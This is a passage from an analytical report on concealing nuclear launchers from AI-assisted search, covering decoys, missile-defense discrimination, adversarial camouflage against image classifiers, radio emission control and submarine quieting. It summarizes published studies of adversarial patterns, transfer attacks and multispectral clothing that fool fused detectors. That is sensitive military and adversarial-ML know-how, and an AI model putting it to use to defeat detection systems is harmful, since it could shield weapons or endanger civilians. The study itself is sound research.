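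The supporters' reply was weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union would have learned from the inspection doors what results to expect from a working sensor. A sensor that picked out exactly one shelter in each of 200 clusters was almost certainly detecting something real, whereas a seeker searching open roads has no such check. Even so, the United States could have planted the pattern by making one simulator in each cluster slightly different from the rest. A Soviet planner could not have ruled that out without a spy or knowledge of the physical reason for the difference.

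President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, after criticism of their cost, complexity, and effects on local people and land, so there is no evidence of how well the simulators would have worked against Soviet sensors.

### A missile that looks like a truck

Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet program of the 1980s to disguise an intercontinental missile itself by putting it and its launcher in a vehicle that looked identical to a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They conclude that these vehicles would have been indistinguishable from other trucks on Soviet highways in even the sharpest satellite images. Their source for the disguise is a Russian military website, so the details are uncertain. The missile project, called Kuryer, certainly existed. According to the Federation of American Scientists page *RSS-40 Kuryer*, engineers had tested the main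 components and were ready for flight tests when the Soviet leadership stopped the program on October 6, 1991.

Such a disguise is an example of anti-simulation, and it solves much of the matching problem. Instead of building 500 replicas of a rare and complicated object, the hider makes 100 launchers look like a common one. Freight companies already operate the lookalikes, which have real engines, drivers and years of ordinary behavior. Suppose that 200,000 of the million trucks in the previous section's example are the model that the launcher imitates, and that the seeker's imaging sensors can't tell them apart. The sensors' likelihood ratio is then one, so each truck of that model has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a launcher, however often the seeker photographs it.

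Adding a different kind of data may still help the seeker. Freight trucks visit warehouses and pay tolls, and their drivers carry phones. A truck with a nuclear missile inside needs guards and a way to receive orders, and its commander will want to keep it away from crowds and accidents. An escort may expose the truck, but without one the state is trusting a nuclear weapon to a few people in an ordinary-looking vehicle. The seeker can also watch the missile bases and follow whatever comes out, so the hider has to bring the trucks out unseen or send out many others with them. Better fusion is therefore likely to make the seeker rely less on a truck's appearance and more on the record of its movements.

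The missile must also be small enough for the vehicle that hides it. Medalia notes that the MX was too large to move freely on land, so the United States could not have hidden it on its highways even if the public had agreed. Trains can carry heavier loads, and the Soviet Union disguised launchers for its SS-24 missile as railway cars. According to The War Zone's *The Soviet Union’s Railway-Based Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Had An Inflatable Nosecone*, these launchers could use a 99,000-mile rail network and would have been almost impossible to find and track consistently. But a train can't leave its tracks, so a searcher who loses one can limit the search to the lines it could have taken.

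Anti-simulation endangers civilians by using them as cover. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the disguise is meant to make that impossible. The War Zone, in *North Korean Rocket Launcher Disguised as Civilian Truck May Just Have Appeared*, points out that any anonymous-looking truck might now conceal rocket artillery. Troops who believe this have a reason to fire at trucks in general. In the previous section's example, the first sensor wrongly flagged 100 ordinary trucks, and each of those errors could kill a driver in a conventional attack on the launchers. In a nuclear attack, the victims would include everyone who lived near the road.

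### What missile defense has learned about decoys

Engineers have studied decoys longest in ballistic missile defense, where the attacker is the hider and the defender is the seeker. American work began in the early 1950s. After a long-range missile's engines burn out, the warhead coasts through space with the spent rocket stage, loose fragments and any decoys. The defender has to work out which object is the warhead, a task called midcourse discrimination. In 2010 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defined the task to include telling the warhead apart from ordinary debris as well as deliberate decoys, as FAS reported when a summary of the panel's classified study was released.

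Light decoys work in space because there is almost no air to slow them down. A balloon made of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead about a meter long. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the time in space at 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. The balloon falls behind the warhead only when they reenter the atmosphere, less than a minute before impact. The attacker can also enclose the warhead in a balloon like the others, a technique called anti-simulation, so the empty balloons don't need to resemble a bare warhead.

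The United States has tried several kinds of sensor against this problem. Large ground radars track the cloud of objects but show little detail. A radar on a floating platform uses a shorter wavelength and shows more detail, but its field of view is too narrow to follow several missiles at once. A newer radar in Alaska can follow several at once, but in less detail. The interceptor's infrared sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before the collision and can distinguish their shapes only in the last few seconds. The government cancelled a planned group of infrared tracking satellites in 2013, and its 2022 budget request ended funding for drones that would have examined the objects with lasers.

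The American Physical Society concluded that distinguishing warheads from decoys remains an unsolved problem and that the Missile Defense Agency has made little progress on it. The current US system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, under conditions that favored the defense. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) made the same criticism, noting that the method assumes detailed advance knowledge of the attacker's warheads and decoys.

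The study covers only North Korean missiles over the next 15 years and predicts that the system will have little success even against those, except in the simplest attacks. The Pentagon's testing office is somewhat more favorable, finding that the full system had shown it could stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk at a meeting of the society, repeated that the system had yet to show it could reliably defend against a realistic threat.

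There is also evidence that good decoys are hard to make. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts a 1961 Soviet test in which radar operators could tell inflatable decoys from the missile and intercepted it early. This account comes from the defense's chief designer. In the 1960s, the US Air Force found that its clouds of radar-reflecting strips did not fully hide the warhead, and many of its engineers came to prefer extra warheads, which cost about as much as decoys and were more certain to get through. Britain's Chevaline system, which carried balloons and heavy decoys with small thrusters to offset the effect of thin air, took many years and was very expensive.

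These cases are evidence against the idea that any country can improvise a reliable decoy. They are weaker evidence about today's defenses, because the early decoys had a harder task. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the interceptors of that time carried nuclear warheads and only had to explode within a few kilometers of the target. The defenses also worked above the atmosphere and inside it, where air resistance exposes light objects. A modern interceptor has to hit the warhead itself, at about 10 kilometers per second.

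Part of this experience applies to launchers on the ground, because a counterforce seeker, like a missile defender, has to succeed almost completely on its first real attempt. The American defense reportedly had to be 95% effective, and its designers had to show this with 95% confidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that complex weapons ever perform that well against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. A seeker planning to destroy 100 launchers would need to do even better.

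Conditions on the ground differ from those in space, however. A balloon that passes for a warhead in space would make a poor decoy launcher in a field, where it would sway in the wind and leave no ruts. Someone searching for launchers on the ground also has weeks instead of minutes and can return to the same object with other sensors. They may have followed the object from its garrison, whereas in space all the objects leave one rocket at nearly the same time and share the same history. But launchers can also hide among trees, in tunnels and in ordinary traffic, none of which exist in space. The missile-defense record is therefore good evidence that adding sensors does not automatically expose decoys, but it provides little evidence about whether cheap decoys would work on the ground.

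### Is a decoy worth its price?

A decoy makes economic sense if it costs the hider less than it costs the seeker. The seeker pays to examine it, and if it believes the decoy, it also pays for the weapons it fires:

*cost imposed = cost of examining the decoy + chance that the seeker believes it × cost of the weapons it attracts*

Missile defense gives the clearest figures. According to the American Physical Society, an interceptor costs about $70 million, and the United States would fire four or five at each object it could not rule out. A decoy that always fooled the defense would use up at least $280 million worth of interceptors, and one that fooled it only 10% of the time would use up at least $28 million worth on average. A balloon should cost much less than that to manufacture. But development costs also count, and if a program the size of Chevaline produced only a few dozen decoys,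 each one might cost more than the interceptors it used up.

For launchers on the ground, the result depends on how well the seeker can locate each object. Suppose, for illustration, that a delivered warhead costs $20 million and examining a decoy costs nothing. Suppose also that a stationary decoy costs $1 million and fools the seeker 5% of the time, while a crewed decoy that drives around costs $10 million and fools it 50% of the time.

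| | Cost imposed, barrage of 12 warheads | Cost imposed, one warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary decoy ($1 million) | $12 million | $1 million |
| Mobile decoy ($10 million) | $120 million | $10 million |

Both decoys return $12 for every dollar spent if the seeker has to use a barrage, but only break even if one warhead is enough. The mobile decoy costs ten times as much and is ten times as likely to succeed, so it is no better value. Extra realism is worth buying only if it raises the chance of being believed by a larger factor than it raises the price. The comparison also suggests that decoys are worth most when the seeker is already struggling to track moving targets.

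Seekers are limited by time as well as money, since none can build hundreds of warheads or interceptors during a crisis. For this reason, Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, recommends decoys, including underwater drones that imitate missile submarines, to give the attacker more platforms to identify and attack.

Keating makes a similar argument about Chinese missiles and American ships. Keating commanded the American side in a US Naval War College game and used ship configurations that distorted radar images. The opponent used up more than a quarter of its missiles within a few days. This illustrates what would follow if deception worked, but a wargame's rules decide whether it does. Keating also suggests that layered deception might raise the number of missiles needed for a likely hit from 12 to about 48. That figure is hard to reconcile with the example's assumption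 that each missile has a 90% chance of killing an undefended ship. At that rate, two missiles would give a 99% chance of at least one hit.

The formula has a more serious weakness when a whole class of decoys can fail together, as the MX plan shows. The Soviet Union needed 23 warheads per missile if the secret held, but only one if it failed. It could have waited until it could tell missiles from simulators, and then attacked with one warhead per missile. Averaging the two cases ignores this option. With a 50% chance of each, the average is 12 warheads to destroy a missile that carried ten, which makes the plan look like a small success for the hider.

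A 50% chance that a decoy will be believed can therefore describe two different situations. In one, half of the decoys fool the seeker whatever it does, so the hider has reliable protection. In the other, there is an even chance that the seeker has learned to recognize all of them, so the hider may have no protection. The hider cannot tell which situation it is in. That is a reason to buy several different kinds of decoy, even when one kind is the best value for money.

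## Camouflage against machine-learning classifiers

Decoys protect a launcher by giving the seeker too many candidate targets, whereas camouflage is meant to keep the launcher from becoming a candidate at all. When software selects the candidates, camouflage can either reduce what the sensors detect or alter it so that the software misclassifies the launcher.

### Less signal, or a misleading one

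Ordinary camouflage takes the first approach. A net breaks up a launcher's outline, insulation reduces the heat that reaches an infrared camera, and paint brings the launcher's color closer to that of the ground. This works against both people and machines because less information about the launcher reaches the sensor. If a netted launcher and a clump of bushes produce the same image, the likelihood ratio is one, and better software can't raise it.

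An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err. An altered image of a launcher still shows the launcher, and a person would usually see it at once. A neural network uses a large set of numbers, learned from examples, to turn an image into a score for each possible label. Someone who has those numbers can calculate how changing each pixel would raise or lower the score for "launcher", then make many changes that all lower it. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to train the network, but they adjust the numbers instead of the image.

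Once the searching side discovers an adversarial pattern, it can retrain its model on pictures of the pattern, but retraining can't recover information that ordinary camouflage kept from the sensor. Adversarial patterns don't fool human analysts, but analysts mostly review the objects that the software flags, so they may never look at a launcher that it missed.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a fixed color palette and optimizes only the arrangement of the patches. The resulting patterns resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage, but they also made several modern detectors worse at finding people. This avoids a practical problem with many earlier adversarial patterns, which were so garish that they would have attracted attention.

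### How much the hider needs to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the model and can directly calculate which changes will fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so it builds a substitute and designs a pattern that fools the substitute. If the pattern also fools the real model, the attack has transferred. This can happen because models that learn from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

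*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical search by American forces for one valuable enemy asset, using optical cameras, SAR and SIGINT. The researchers asked whether adversarial attacks could hide the asset, and left decoys for later work. Their first experiment measured how much it helps an attacker to know the searcher's model. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and dogs. A small network labeled 73% of the pictures correctly before the attack.

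| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even an attacker who knew nothing about the network made it nearly useless. Blurring the uninformed attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy under attack only to 20%. These results suggest that keeping a model secret does little to protect it.

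That conclusion does not carry over well to launchers. The attacker could change every pixel of a digital picture, while a hider can only repaint the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the substitute models may have come out very similar to the original. Later work has found that transfer varies much more. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to hide people from the detector Faster R-CNN. In simulation it worked 93% of the time against that detector and 96% against a close relative, but only 56% against the newer YOLOv9. Clothing designed against YOLOv8 worked 67% of the time against YOLOv8 and 14% against YOLOv9. A hider that has to guess which model the seeker uses might therefore get excellent concealment or almost none.

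### From the computer to the desert

Researchers test these patterns in three settings. In a digital test, they use software to paste the pattern into an image. In a laboratory test, they make the pattern and photograph it under controlled conditions, often at close range. In a field test, they put it on a real object outdoors and view it from distances and angles closer to those of a real search. Papers often describe laboratory tests as physical or real-world. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested vehicle patterns on 1:24 scale model cars, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used projected images and 3D-printed models 18 centimeters long.

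In a field test, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the jeep or laid them along its route, then ran the video through detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The team measured performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects whether a detector locates and labels objects correctly. When software pasted a large pattern into drone images of a military vehicle, one detector's score fell from 71 to 2. An untrained, random pattern of the same size left the score at 71, so the drop was due to the pattern's design rather than the area it covered.

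The printed patterns did far worse. Zhang and colleagues report that they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet. In their example from that height, the software marked the jeep as two objects instead of one, which would do little to hide it from a seeker. Hartnett and colleagues report that they found no frame in which the printed patterns worked as intended. The two accounts probably differ because Zhang and colleagues count any disruption as an effect, so Hartnett and colleagues' account is the better guide for someone trying to hide a vehicle.

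Much of the failure came from the size of the prints. One pattern was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel in the satellite images it was based on covered 30 centimeters of ground. A full-size copy would have been 48 meters across, but the team's largest print was 1.2 meters across. In a digital check, changing the pattern's relative size to 89.5% canceled its effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field to work at operational distances, which is too large for a launcher to carry.

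The team's patterns were fragile, but a hider could make better ones. The team used one attack method and trained only one pattern to cope with changes in scale. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, training at several scales raised their clothing's success rate from 59% to 93%. Yan and colleagues also printed the clothing, filmed it outdoors from a drone, and report that it remained effective as the distance, angle and wearer's pose changed. But they trained it for cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, while an imaging satellite usually looks down much more steeply.

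*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) is a better guide to overhead search. The team designed decals for vehicle roofs, using only colors that their printer could produce and details that the camera could resolve. Comparing each decal with a control of the same size showed that much of the raw success against object detectors came from putting anything at all on the roof. After subtracting that effect, the decals never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the detectors' failures. They did better against some models that classify every pixel separately, with a net success of about 12% in the simulation that the team tried to reproduce physically. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the simulated 12%, since the upper limit on their effect was 13%.

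Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier, more successful experiment by Du and colleagues, who put patterns on and around real cars and found that the patterns still worked against an overhead detector.

Satellite resolution remains a serious obstacle to this kind of camouflage. The simulated camera in the decal study covered 5.6 centimeters of ground per pixel, so a two-meter decal was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with half-meter pixels, the same decal would be four pixels wide. A launcher 20 meters long and 3 meters wide would fill about 40 by 6 pixels, enough for a few broad areas of color, as in ordinary camouflage, but not for the fine patterns that these methods usually produce.

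### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even an excellent pattern would fail against video. They calculated that if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for good software to track it. According to a note in the study, this assumes that errors are independent from one frame to the next.

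If that assumption holds, the argument is strong. A minute of video has 1,800 frames, and the chance of fooling the detector in every one would be about 1 in 70 million. The occasional detections would also stand out, because at the 0.01% false-positive rate in the earlier example, an ordinary truck would trigger the software only once every five and a half minutes.

But successive frames are nearly identical. In the RAND team's experiment, the effect of the patterns depended on altitude, which hardly changes in a thirtieth of a second. Suppose that viewing conditions change every five seconds and that the detector either works or fails throughout each stretch. A pattern that succeeds in 99% of these stretches then exposes the vehicle once every 500 seconds on average, and the vehicle has an 89% chance of going undetected in any given minute.

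The risk of detection depends on the number of independent looks, and a high frame rate adds few of them. Satellites mostly take separate images, which provide fewer but more varied looks. If a satellite network photographed a launcher six times a day, a camouflage pattern fooled the classifier 99% of the time, and errors were independent, the classifier would detect the launcher about once every 17 days. If the pattern worked only 70% of the time, the launcher would have a 3% chance of escaping detection in ten independent looks, but that chance might be close to 70% if all ten shared the same angle and light.

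### Radar and radio

The RAND team ran its radar test entirely on a computer. They inserted SAR images of ten types of military vehicle into larger radar scenes and trained a detector that reached a mean average precision of 57%. They then simulated a corner reflector about a foot wide at the center of each vehicle. A corner reflector is a metal shape that sends radar waves back toward their source and appears as a bright spot. The detector's score fell to 32%, while reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%.

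That recovery helps the seeker, but the retrained detector was tested on the same kind of reflector in the same central position. Zhang and colleagues expected that large enough reflectors, or enough small ones, could hide a scene completely. They still considered reflectors a poor choice because bright spots attract attention and invite a closer look with a camera. A hider could respond by also putting reflectors on hundreds of ordinary trucks, where they would serve as decoys.

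Newer radar attacks are more realistic but have been tested only in simulation. Earlier designs assumed that the hider knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *SAIPAS*, and four simulated reflectors still fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time in a white-box attack. They report that nobody has published a validated flight test of such an attack.

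For SIGINT, the RAND team used recorded speech, partly because public data allowed them to keep the work unclassified. Their software identified the right speaker in 82% of Mandarin Chinese clips. Accuracy fell to 70% under an adversarial attack that added faint noise, but to 56% with ordinary static and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial method was built to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The attack also failed when the team sent the altered recordings by radio, although Zhang and colleagues note that newer attacks had worked through the air in quiet rooms.

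The speech test has little bearing on a search for launchers in any case. Several receivers can still locate a transmitter when the voice is disguised, and the searcher needs the location most.

### Does fusion protect the seeker?

Zhang and colleagues recommended fusion as a defense, reasoning that a printed pattern would not fool a radar or a radio receiver. They did not test this. Their evidence about fusion is a case study of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software reclassified the pedestrian, who was walking with a bicycle, at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement.

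The case shows that an object unusual enough to confuse one sensor's software can confuse another's too, so a majority vote among sensors may fail. Zhang and colleagues recommended software that keeps following an object whatever its current label. The crash also suggests that, if the tracking software is badly designed, a pattern could break the track on a launcher by making the software keep changing its label, even if the launcher stays visible.

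Adversarial attacks can now fool visible and infrared cameras at the same time, whereas the study stated that they worked on only one kind of sensor at a time. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that fooling both is difficult because an infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so a printed texture has no direct equivalent in hot or cold materials. *CDUPatch* (2025) gets around this by using the link between a surface's color and its appearance in infrared, so that one pattern affects both cameras.

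*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that combines printed colors with areas of material that hide body heat. The team designed the clothing on a 3D model to work from every side. Cameras took 5,220 pairs of images of five volunteers wearing it indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 meters.

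| Detector | People missed in ordinary clothing | People missed in patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion of raw data | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Feature fusion | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Decision fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible camera alone | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Infrared camera alone | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The patterned clothing averaged 71.0%, down from 99.6% in simulation. Fusion gave no protection at any stage, and the fused detectors missed more people than either single-camera detector. However, these attacks were on known models, and in simulation, clothing designed against raw-data fusion worked only 11.2% of the time against decision fusion. The team largely solved this by designing one pattern against all the fusion types together. That pattern worked 76% to 99% of the time against detectors it was not designed for.

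This is the best physical evidence that one pattern can defeat a fused system, but the test was on people a few meters from the sensors. Each square of the pattern was 2.5 centimeters wide, so a half-meter satellite pixel would blend 400 of them. The experiment also didn't include radar or radio detection. To hide from those as well, someone would have to make the pattern consistent with their radar signature and radio silence, which nobody in these studies attempted.

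Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked the fusion step. Fusion software usually relies on an object appearing in the same place in the visible and infrared images. In digital tests on drone images of vehicles, a camouflage pattern alone made a fused detector miss 44% of its targets. When the team also shifted the vehicle slightly in the infrared image, the detector missed 60%. They made that shift by editing the image, and paint cannot produce it. The result reveals a weakness that an attacker might exploit with false data, but it is not good evidence that camouflage works.

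### A failure that needed no attacker

Unfamiliar conditions can defeat a classifier without any adversarial pattern. In the US Air Force experiment mentioned earlier, target-recognition software was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result in December 2021, called the software "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

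The public evidence consists of Simpson's remarks, which include no sample size and only a rough figure, "maybe about 25 percent". The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles had all changed since training, so it is impossible to say which change reduced performance the most. Still, these conditions would arise in any military search, and the software's confidence score did not indicate a problem.

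A hider can create unfamiliar conditions without knowing anything about the seeker's model. New nets or an altered outline might be enough. But the hider can't predict how the model will err. The software could miss an odd-looking vehicle, or it could raise an alarm because the vehicle looks odd.

More varied training data should reduce the problem but is hard to get. Few photographs exist of foreign missiles in unusual settings, whereas driverless-car companies can photograph pedestrians from every angle. Lemeire and colleagues describe the same difficulty with SAR, where classifiers are sensitive to the viewing angle and labeled images are scarce because they are expensive and often secret. Engineers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images, which should work well for new angles on a known launcher but less well for wartime camouflage new to the seeker.

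TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes later Air Force exercises in which software proposed courses of action, some of them nonsensical, to human staff. Proposing courses of action is a different task from recognizing a missile in an image, so these exercises do not show how far target recognition has improved.

### Retraining and newer models

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which engineers create attacked images and add them, correctly labeled, to the training data. In digital tests by Zhu, Ming and colleagues, it cut the success rate of their attack on one detector from 78.4% to 52.1%, while two methods of cleaning up the images left the rate above 73%. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tried eight defenses against their clothing, including adversarial training, and report that the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. The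 detector in RAND's radar test recovered almost completely, but this looks like the exception, probably because it had to learn only one simple disturbance.

Some defenses make matters worse. The RAND team considered training several models and keeping some in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use, but this left less training data for each model. Under a black-box attack, three models each trained on a third of the pictures scored only 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of them.

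Newer models seem to help somewhat, though not consistently. Zhu, Ming and colleagues designed their pattern against COMO, a fusion detector published in 2026, yet it worked less well against COMO (64%) than against another fusion detector, C2Former (87%). In the tests by Yan and colleagues, YOLOv9 resisted camouflage better than YOLOv8, but so did the much older YOLOv3. These detectors are fairly small, and none of the experiments used a military system or the largest models now available. A seeker looking for a few hundred launchers could run a much larger model on every large vehicle in its images. Such a model might well recognize a launcher that a small detector misses, as a person would, but these experiments didn't test that.

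Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, agree with RAND that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. They base this on earlier studies rather than new tests. Field results since 2022 mostly support them for overhead images, but the clothing experiments show that adversarial patterns are a much more serious problem at close range, so drones that can fly near their targets are more exposed to them than satellites are.

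When the targets are nuclear launchers, retraining may also come too late. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software fix takes days to weeks after someone notices an attack, and that installing it takes hours more. Noticing the attack depends largely on luck and spot checks, because a missed launcher triggers no alarm. A hider could keep patterned covers in storage until a crisis so that the seeker could not learn from them beforehand, but it would then be relying on a pattern it had never tested against the seeker's real model. If the seeker did obtain a picture of the covers, it could use the pattern to identify launchers, since no ordinary truck would carry it.

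Even a pattern that will probably fail can make a disarming strike less attractive. In the earlier example, where the seeker's system had a 5% chance of general failure, the attack destroyed all 100 launchers about 86% of the time. If an untested pattern raised the chance of general failure to 30%, the attack would destroy them all only 63% of the time. But the pattern deters only if the seeker's leaders know that it might exist. Otherwise they would still expect an 86% chance of destroying every launcher.

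## Radio silence and quiet submarines

A crew that transmits reveals its launcher, even if the launcher is well camouflaged. The crew can stay off the air, but is then harder to command, warn or recall. Missile submarines face the same trade-off and must also limit their noise, because sound travels well in water.

### How receivers locate a transmitter

The simplest way to locate a transmitter is to measure the bearing of its signal with a group of antennas at each of two places and find where the bearings cross. At a distance of 500 kilometers, an error of one degree moves the estimate by almost 9 kilometers, so bearings may only narrow the area the seeker has to search.

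Arrival times are usually more precise. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one satellite 100 microseconds before another, the transmitter is 30 kilometers closer to the first. The points on the ground that fit this difference form a curve. A third satellite gives another curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. If the satellites' clocks agree to within 100 nanoseconds, each distance comparison is off by about 30 meters. The final position can be several times less accurate if the curves cross at a narrow angle.

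Frequency measurements also place the transmitter somewhere along a curve. A satellite moving toward a transmitter receives a slightly higher frequency than one moving away. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometers per second, which shifts a 300-megahertz signal by up to 7.5 kilohertz. Two satellites that compare both arrival time and frequency can often locate a transmitter on the ground from a single transmission. Fetter and Sankaran note that companies already use small satellites to collect radio signals and track ships, and that satellites might track nuclear forces in the same way if those forces' emissions are distinctive.

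Machine learning can help the seeker recognize which transmitter it has located. Two radios of the same model have slightly different parts, so they may start up differently or drift in frequency by different amounts. A neural network can learn these differences from recordings and recognize a radio when it transmits from somewhere else, even if the message is encrypted. But temperature, terrain and the receiver also alter the signal, so a network trained on a radio's signal one day may not recognize it on another. The crew can also swap radios to avoid being recognized.

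Software can learn routines as well. It might find that a garrison reports at six every morning, or that one station always answers another within a minute. These patterns help with association, or matching signals to their sources. A radio used in the same pattern as a missile unit's radios probably belongs to such a unit, even if the seeker has never recorded that radio.

### Emission control and its price

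Crews that have to transmit can send a message in a very short burst, or change frequency many times a second in a pattern that only the intended receiver knows. Both methods make interception less likely, but they help little once several satellites have recorded the signal, because a single burst may be enough to locate its source.

Communicating by buried cable or laser avoids most of this risk. A satellite can't intercept a signal inside a cable, and a laser beam is so narrow that a receiver has to be almost in its path. But a cable works only where the hider has laid one, and a seeker that finds its connection points can watch them. Lasers need a clear line of sight, which fog, hills and trees can block.

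Emission control rarely means total silence. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Run Silent, Not Deep*, a naval veteran recalls that the frigate *Antrim* controlled its emissions in the 1980s but was not always silent. In an exercise, the veteran's crew used only passive sensors, which emit nothing, to place two simulated missiles within the required area around a target more than 50 miles away. A silent crew can therefore still fight if it has permission. Nuclear crews normally have to wait for an order, so they depend much more on communication.

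The safest arrangement is for a station to broadcast orders to the whole force while the crews listen without transmitting. But headquarters then doesn't know whether anyone received the message. A launcher that doesn't reply may be obeying the rule of silence, have a broken antenna, or have been destroyed. Recalling an order is particularly risky, because a crew that misses the recall may still act on the original order.

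Warnings can also arrive too late. Suppose a launcher receives messages only by cable and connects for five minutes in every hour. If headquarters detects an attack 20 minutes before impact, there is a 58% chance that the launcher won't connect in time to receive the warning. Listening constantly to a radio broadcast removes this delay, but the seeker can jam the broadcast or destroy the station.

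Submarines have a harder version of the problem because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very low frequencies penetrate a few tens of meters at most and carry little data, so a deeper submarine must trail an antenna closer to the surface. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines can deter only if enough of them can receive launch orders at any time during a crisis or war. They can receive those orders without replying, so emission control suits them much better than it suits a command post.

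A command post has to send orders as well as receive them. It can run a cable to an antenna several kilometers away, so that a seeker who locates the transmitter finds the antenna instead of the staff. But the seeker can still destroy the antenna and cut the staff off.

### False traffic and revealing silences

The hider can also transmit more. Fetter and Sankaran argue that generative AI could produce many false transmissions that would be hard to tell from real ones, and that deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for every authentic one would be fairly simple and cheap. They cite no test of this.

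AI probably helps the hider most by faking the pattern of radio traffic. Military messages are normally encrypted, so the seeker learns mainly from who transmits, when, where and for how long. Software could generate believable transmission schedules for thousands of imaginary stations. The hider's own units could still pick out real orders, because only those would carry the right cryptographic code.

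The rest of the signature is harder to fake with software. A decoy transmitter has to move like a launcher and use a radio that a neural network trained on small defects would classify as authentic. Suppose 100 real transmitters have 200 decoys each, and the seeker uses radar images and radio characteristics to reject 99% of the 20,000 decoys. That leaves 200 false targets, twice the number of real ones. But as with decoy launchers, a shared flaw could expose all the decoys at once, for example if they used the same cheap radio.

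Silence can also be evidence when it breaks a pattern. Suppose the radios at a missile garrison are silent on 2% of ordinary days but on 80% of days when launchers are about to leave. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the odds of a departure on any day are 1 to 1,000, silence raises them to 1 to 25, or a chance of about 4%. That is far from proof, but it would justify pointing a satellite at the garrison.

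The hider can weaken this clue by going silent more often. If the garrison is silent on 40% of ordinary days, the likelihood ratio falls to two. The hider can also leave transmitters behind to continue the usual traffic after the launchers have gone. This may be the best use for AI-generated messages, because the seeker already expects a transmitter at the garrison and the deception has to last only a few hours.

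### What reveals a submarine

The machinery and propellers of nuclear submarines make noise that passive sonar can detect. Designers reduce this noise by isolating the machinery from the hull and reshaping the propellers, and crews reduce it further by moving slowly. Stefanick argues that modern submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. The British submarine *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

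The sea limits what better software can do. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can change the strength of the arriving sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Stefanick writes that such variations can reduce detection ranges more than decades of submarine quieting have. In simulations by Gilli (2024), warming oceans also shorten acoustic detection ranges in most areas over the longer term.

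Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. But its range is short: for one type of sonar in the Yellow Sea, Stefanick gives typical ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometers, depending on season and depth. The pulse also reveals the searcher, and the submarine can hear it from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine. Separating the transmitter from a network of silent receivers reduces this problem, because the submarine can't tell where the receivers are.

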